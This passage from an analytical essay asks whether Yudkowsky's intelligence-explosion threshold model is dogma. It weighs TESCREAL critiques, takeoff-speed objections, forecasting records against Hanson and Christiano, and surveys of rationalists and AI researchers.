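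He took his warning about persuasive arguments from Scott Alexander, one of the rationalist community's best-known writers. As a young man, Alexander had noticed that every crank history convinced him until he read the rebuttal, which convinced him too. Alexander used this experience to explain why a reader might sensibly refuse to follow a clever argument to its conclusion.

The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made the religious comparison famous in 2023 with the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, extropians and cosmists imagine posthuman life spreading through space, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from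 Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the moral framework behind much of the drive for artificial general intelligence to twentieth-century eugenics. Torres, a former transhumanist, wrote in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that atheists had invented a secular religion in which people build their own heaven and an AI takes the place of God.

The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan accepts part of this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. A medieval peasant would think that Republicans and Democrats had a lot in common, because both take voting and free speech for granted. Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen likewise share assumptions that strike outsiders as strange, though Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one idea on the list as if they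 accepted all of them.

The acronym is especially unhelpful for judging beliefs about an intelligence explosion, because the people it covers don't all hold the threshold model. Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements as a TESCREAList. That includes both Yudkowsky and Kurzweil, whose schools make contradictory claims about how AI will develop. It also includes Andreessen. Brennan told Religion News Service (*Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, 2026) that Andreessen expects AI to change the world the way the internet did.

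In the same article, the philosopher Seth Lazar, of the Australian National University, calls the TESCREAL framework "highly polemical" and complains that it leaves out strands of AI's history that don't fit. Torres replied that polemic is in the eye of the beholder and that such a powerful movement deserves some anger. In an October 2025 piece for Truthdig, Torres also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding a radical transhumanist agenda behind their concern for safety. But Yudkowsky has argued for transhumanism in public since the 1990s, and even a secret agenda would have no bearing on whether returns to research effort are above or below 1.

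### Attacks on the argument

Karnofsky also objected that the institute's work mattered only if AI made a "discrete jump" to general intelligence, and he thought nobody had publicly argued that such a jump was likely. He expected specialised programs to overtake people in one field after another. By the time general AI arrived, these programs would have changed the world so much that theories from 2012 would be useless, like plans for Facebook drawn up before the internet. He added that the idea of a self-improving algorithm sounded powerful but did not seem to have led to many cases of explosive improvement in software.

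Karnofsky was a little unfair, since Yudkowsky had published his arguments about the keyhole and the chimpanzee four years earlier. But Yudkowsky had not turned them into a model anyone could test, and he did not ask other researchers to help him do so until 2013. Karnofsky also made a poor forecast. He thought people should picture future AI as a tool like Google Maps, which displays routes but does not drive, whereas companies now sell AI agents that act for their users. He later came to take the dangers of AI much more seriously. Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded, gave MIRI millions of dollars, and he joined Anthropic in 2025.

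In his best argument about self-improvement, Cegłowski pointed out that he can't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat until he is the best neurosurgeon who ever lived. A hard takeoff requires an AI to have a part that, when improved, makes the AI better at the next improvement. The successful systems of 2016 had no such part. Developers trained fairly simple networks on large amounts of data, and could improve a finished network only by retraining it on more.

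That was a good description of AI then and for several years after. It is less convincing now that AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, because an AI doesn't need to modify its own network if it can improve the software that trains the next one. Cegłowski's point about retraining still applies to the speed of improvement, since each new network takes time to train.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three critics founded Mechanize, and they write that other people say the company's work will destroy the world. They therefore have an interest in whether the book is right, but that doesn't refute their criticism.

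Barnett and his co-founders complain that the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes predictions about superintelligence but none about the systems that come before it, so nothing that happens beforehand can count against it. They find the method closer to theology than to science, because Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about ideal, all-powerful beings, explain themselves through parables, and finish with a choice between salvation and extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares also discount the friendly behaviour of today's chatbots, on the grounds that many different goals could produce it. Barnett and his co-founders respond by comparing the chatbots to a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. Many motives could explain the cookies, including a plan to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should believe in such a plot without specific evidence of it.

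Most of this concerns what AI will want, not how fast it will improve. The book's claim that engineers get only one try involves both. Engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and the methods then have to work on AI that could. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line between these two kinds of AI is so sharp. Their example is Microsoft, which is hard to switch off but can't conquer the world. They expect AI to spend a long time in the same middle ground, where developers can find and correct faults, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

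Yudkowsky and Soares had answered the argument that a slow takeoff would be safer with another parable. If people enslave young dragons, it makes little difference how slowly the dragons grow up, because the adults will roast their captors. This fits their view that the wider argument doesn't need a threshold. The critics reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether a slow childhood would make them safer. A slow takeoff would give engineers more chances to test, but tests on weak AI help only if stronger AI behaves the same way.

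Readers on the EA Forum, where a member reposted the essay, objected more generally that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so its absence from weaker ones is poor evidence that it will never appear. One reader who found the case for AI doom fairly convincing thought the book had argued it badly, and wished the critics had answered a better version. Another defended the essay's angry tone, saying that Yudkowsky treats even his allies with "withering contempt". Contempt for opponents can keep a person from learning from them, but readers still have to judge the argument on its merits.

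### What would count against the threshold model?

Evidence can test a theory only against a rival that makes different predictions. Yudkowsky disagreed sharply with people who thought machines would never approach human ability, and events have supported him. But he and Christiano expect much the same things until shortly before the end, which is why they had such trouble finding something to bet on. If steady progress this year isn't evidence against Yudkowsky, then it isn't evidence for Christiano's view over his either.

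Yudkowsky is most confident that an AI well above John von Neumann's level could improve itself to superintelligence. Developers could refute this by building such an AI and watching research continue at an ordinary pace. But if he is right, the test would come too late, because he thinks nobody would survive it. He claims much less about weaker systems. He also often warns that reality may turn out more extreme than the part of his model he is sure of, but seldom that it may turn out less extreme.

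The capability threshold is the hardest part to refute, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't say where it lies. It can still gradually lose credibility. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that one of the next ten generations of AI will cross a threshold, with each equally likely to do so.

| Generations that pass without a jump | Chance that one of the rest will bring it |
|---|---|
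| 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 9 | 9% |

By Bayes' theorem, which Yudkowsky once tried to teach to his mailing list, a believer in thresholds should lose confidence with each generation of AI that improves smoothly on the last. A dogmatist would stay just as confident and expect the jump in a later generation. In his 2008 chapter on AI as a global risk, Yudkowsky thought large jumps probable, and in 2025 he and Soares answered "Probably" when asked whether AI would cross critical thresholds. That looks like a failure to adjust, unless other evidence has offset the smooth progress. Some evidence has counted in his favor, since AI became general and capable sooner than he had expected, but he has never published a calculation that weighs the two.

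Other members of the community have proposed tests that could count for or against the belief early enough to be useful. Two examples are Christiano's four-year doubling of world output and the returns to research effort. If AI did nearly all of its own research and good measurements still showed returns well below 1, the case for a feedback threshold would be much weaker.

One test that Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on after their 2021 debate was whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at no more than 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by at least two to one. This modest shift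 concerns how fast AI learned mathematics, and it doesn't show that AI will cross a threshold.

### Whose forecasts did better?

The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searches about 700 pages of exchanges between Hanson and Yudkowsky from 2008 to 2013 for claims that later events have tested. For each claim, the author asks whether someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by what happened.

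| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of scanned human brains? | Slightly more likely not | Yes | Yudkowsky, though both were very unsure |
| Will AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, as designs converge | No | Hanson |
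| Will one project's improvements help the others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than compute? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Yes, a great deal | Much less, given the right design | Unclear, leaning to Hanson |
| Will progress come from a handful of deep insights? | No, from many small ones | Yes, perhaps about ten | Hanson, on one reading |

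The author puts Hanson a little ahead overall, and allows that a reader who gave great weight to Cyc could call it a draw.

Yudkowsky's worst prediction was about compute. He guessed that a mind about as intelligent as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. Between 2012 and 2020, the compute that developers used for training runs doubled about every six months, or roughly 65,000-fold overall, and the extra compute was nearly always essential to the better results. Yudkowsky has since said that cleverer researchers might have needed far less hardware. That may be true, but the same explanation would fit any amount of hardware. Kaplan's statement that algorithms have lately contributed most to progress supports Yudkowsky somewhat, although those algorithms run on enormous numbers of chips.

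Readers disputed some of the verdicts, especially the one on sharing. The author had pointed out that engineers can combine two image generators with a common ancestor by averaging the numbers inside them. One reader thought this worked only for image generators, and that two language models could learn from each other only by training on each other's output. Another said that developers mostly throw old models away and train new ones, which should have surprised Hanson. Engineers have since learned to merge language models too, though usually only models descended from the same original. Hanson's forecast that designs would converge and improvements would spread seems better supported, because almost the whole industry uses the transformer. This convergence also supports his view that no single project would get far ahead.

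The post also compares how the two men made their forecasts. Hanson relied on patterns that economists had already found in other technologies. Yudkowsky reasoned about compute from human evolution and the size of skulls, and those forecasts mostly failed. His case for a capability threshold rests largely on the same comparison between human and ape brains. This record is a reason to trust the threshold less than the feedback argument, which doesn't depend on that comparison, although a method that fails on one question can succeed on another. None of these forecasts tested the intelligence explosion itself.

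### Who has changed their mind?

Yudkowsky has admitted that he misjudged deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which modern AI depends. He wrote to Jaan Tallinn in September 2021 that during the 2010s it had scaled and generalised "much faster and earlier" than he had argued in his debate with Hanson. But this made him more confident in his conclusion. He wrote elsewhere that reality had turned out to be on the "Eliezer side of Eliezer", meaning further from Hanson's position than his own had been. He recalled that Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many narrow fields, whereas GPT-3 had a simple design and could do many things. The LessWrong post found no clear version in the debate of the forecast Yudkowsky remembered making about this.

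Yudkowsky responded similarly to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned in 2017 to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. He took this as strong evidence that AI could do without humanity's accumulated knowledge. Hanson called it very weak evidence, because he had always allowed for narrow programs that learned quickly. Developers then built far more general systems by training them on a large share of everything people have written, but this has not visibly lowered Yudkowsky's confidence. His uneven treatment of the two results is the best evidence for the complaint by Barnett and colleagues that he fits his theory to events after they happen.

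On another question he has reversed himself completely. In 2000 he wrote that the singularity would be good and that people should help bring it about. As late as 2006, the Singularity Institute was asking for money to build a self-improving AI. He now wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. He abandoned his life's project because he decided it would kill everyone, which shows that he can change his mind. But the change was in what he thought an intelligence explosion would do, and he has expected one throughout.

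Others have changed their views on questions closer to this one. Ajeya Cotra estimated AI's progress and wrote within weeks that her estimate had been too low. By the end of the contest on Jacob Cannell's claims about the brain, its organiser had become much more sceptical of a view he had once taught.

Critics are also slow to change their minds. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a long structured discussion between 11 people who worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them proven forecasters. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other. Even the best events they could find that might change their minds before 2030 would have closed only a small part of the gap. Long-held beliefs about the distant future are hard to change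 in anyone, so Yudkowsky's consistency is weaker evidence of dogma than it would be on a subject where new evidence appears quickly.

### Disagreement inside the community

Scott Alexander's surveys suggest that LessWrong's users have never roughly agreed about the threshold model, which they should if it were dogma. In 2011 the median respondent expected the singularity in 2080, but a quarter expected it by 2050 and another quarter no earlier than 2150. The median had been 2067 in 2009, and by 2023 it had moved to 2040. Respondents therefore pushed the date back when AI seemed to be making little progress and brought it forward when it made a lot, as people following the evidence would.

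In 2012 Alexander also asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100. About 23 per cent chose an engineered pandemic and about 14 per cent chose unfriendly AI. Most of the forum's users were evidently not persuaded that AI was the greatest danger, even though its founder wanted to recruit people to work on AI safety.

These surveys asked users when the singularity would come, but not how abrupt it would be. The closest evidence on abruptness is from a 2020 survey in which Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett questioned 75 researchers in AI safety and governance, a field with many rationalists. In one of the survey's scenarios, which was close to Yudkowsky's, a single hostile AI quickly becomes powerful enough to rule the world. The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely, and most were very unsure of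 their own answers.

Members also criticise the model openly. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, a LessWrong post, revisits Yudkowsky's three schools and judges the intelligence explosion "interestingly wrong". Its author prefers Kurzweil's accelerating change and Vinge's event horizon. The post accepts a limited threshold effect, since larger models sometimes go from failing at a task to doing it passably. But it argues that such a jump only opens up a field and that years of gradual work follow, much as people had language for tens of thousands of years before they had factories. The author also argues that the energy cost of computing would slow any explosion down, and says that practical computers that escape Landauer's limit would prove this wrong.

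The replies were severe. One reader answered that the physical limit is so far above today's computers that it is irrelevant, and asked whether an explosion that took a week instead of a day would count as an "intelligence gust of warm wind". Another said the important threshold was when AI no longer needed human researchers, and that no known model had reached it. A third objected that no singularity had happened, so nobody could yet say which school was right. The objectors had the stronger argument about physics, but none of them treated the author as a heretic. Dissenters on LessWrong more often dispute how fast AI will advance than whether it is dangerous, and this author was hardly an outsider, having put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 30 to 60 per cent.

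The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a sympathetic outsider, discussed the community in *Book Review*, a 2019 post about a journalist's book on it. He wrote that he had once disliked its "cultier aspects", but found as he got to know rationalists that they relish a challenge to their ideas. He is not neutral, since he grew closer to them partly because they had defended him in an online quarrel. Brennan, who lives among rationalists, told Religion News Service about parties where half the guests believe the other half are driving humanity extinct.

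Scholars have studied how the community forms its beliefs but have not measured how readily its members give them up. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the community's forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize contests. They argue that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student may meet the idea of an intelligence explosion on a forum, get careers advice from people who accept it, and then apply for a grant from others who do. Sceptics could drift away without anyone forbidding dissent, which would leave people who argue freely about the details but already accept the premise. This kind of self-selection is a more plausible fault than dogma, and is harder for members to notice.

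AI researchers in general are a useful comparison, because most of them never passed through that chain. In 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues asked 299 of them about the claim that, once AI does nearly all research, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. About 29 per cent thought the argument likely to be right, 24 per cent gave it roughly even odds, and 47 per cent thought it unlikely. Most therefore did not share Yudkowsky's confidence, but just over half gave the idea roughly even odds or better.

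By 2026, outsiders were also trying to measure the feedback. Chan and colleagues, for example, treat its strength as unknown, and readers can check their equations without trusting anything on LessWrong.
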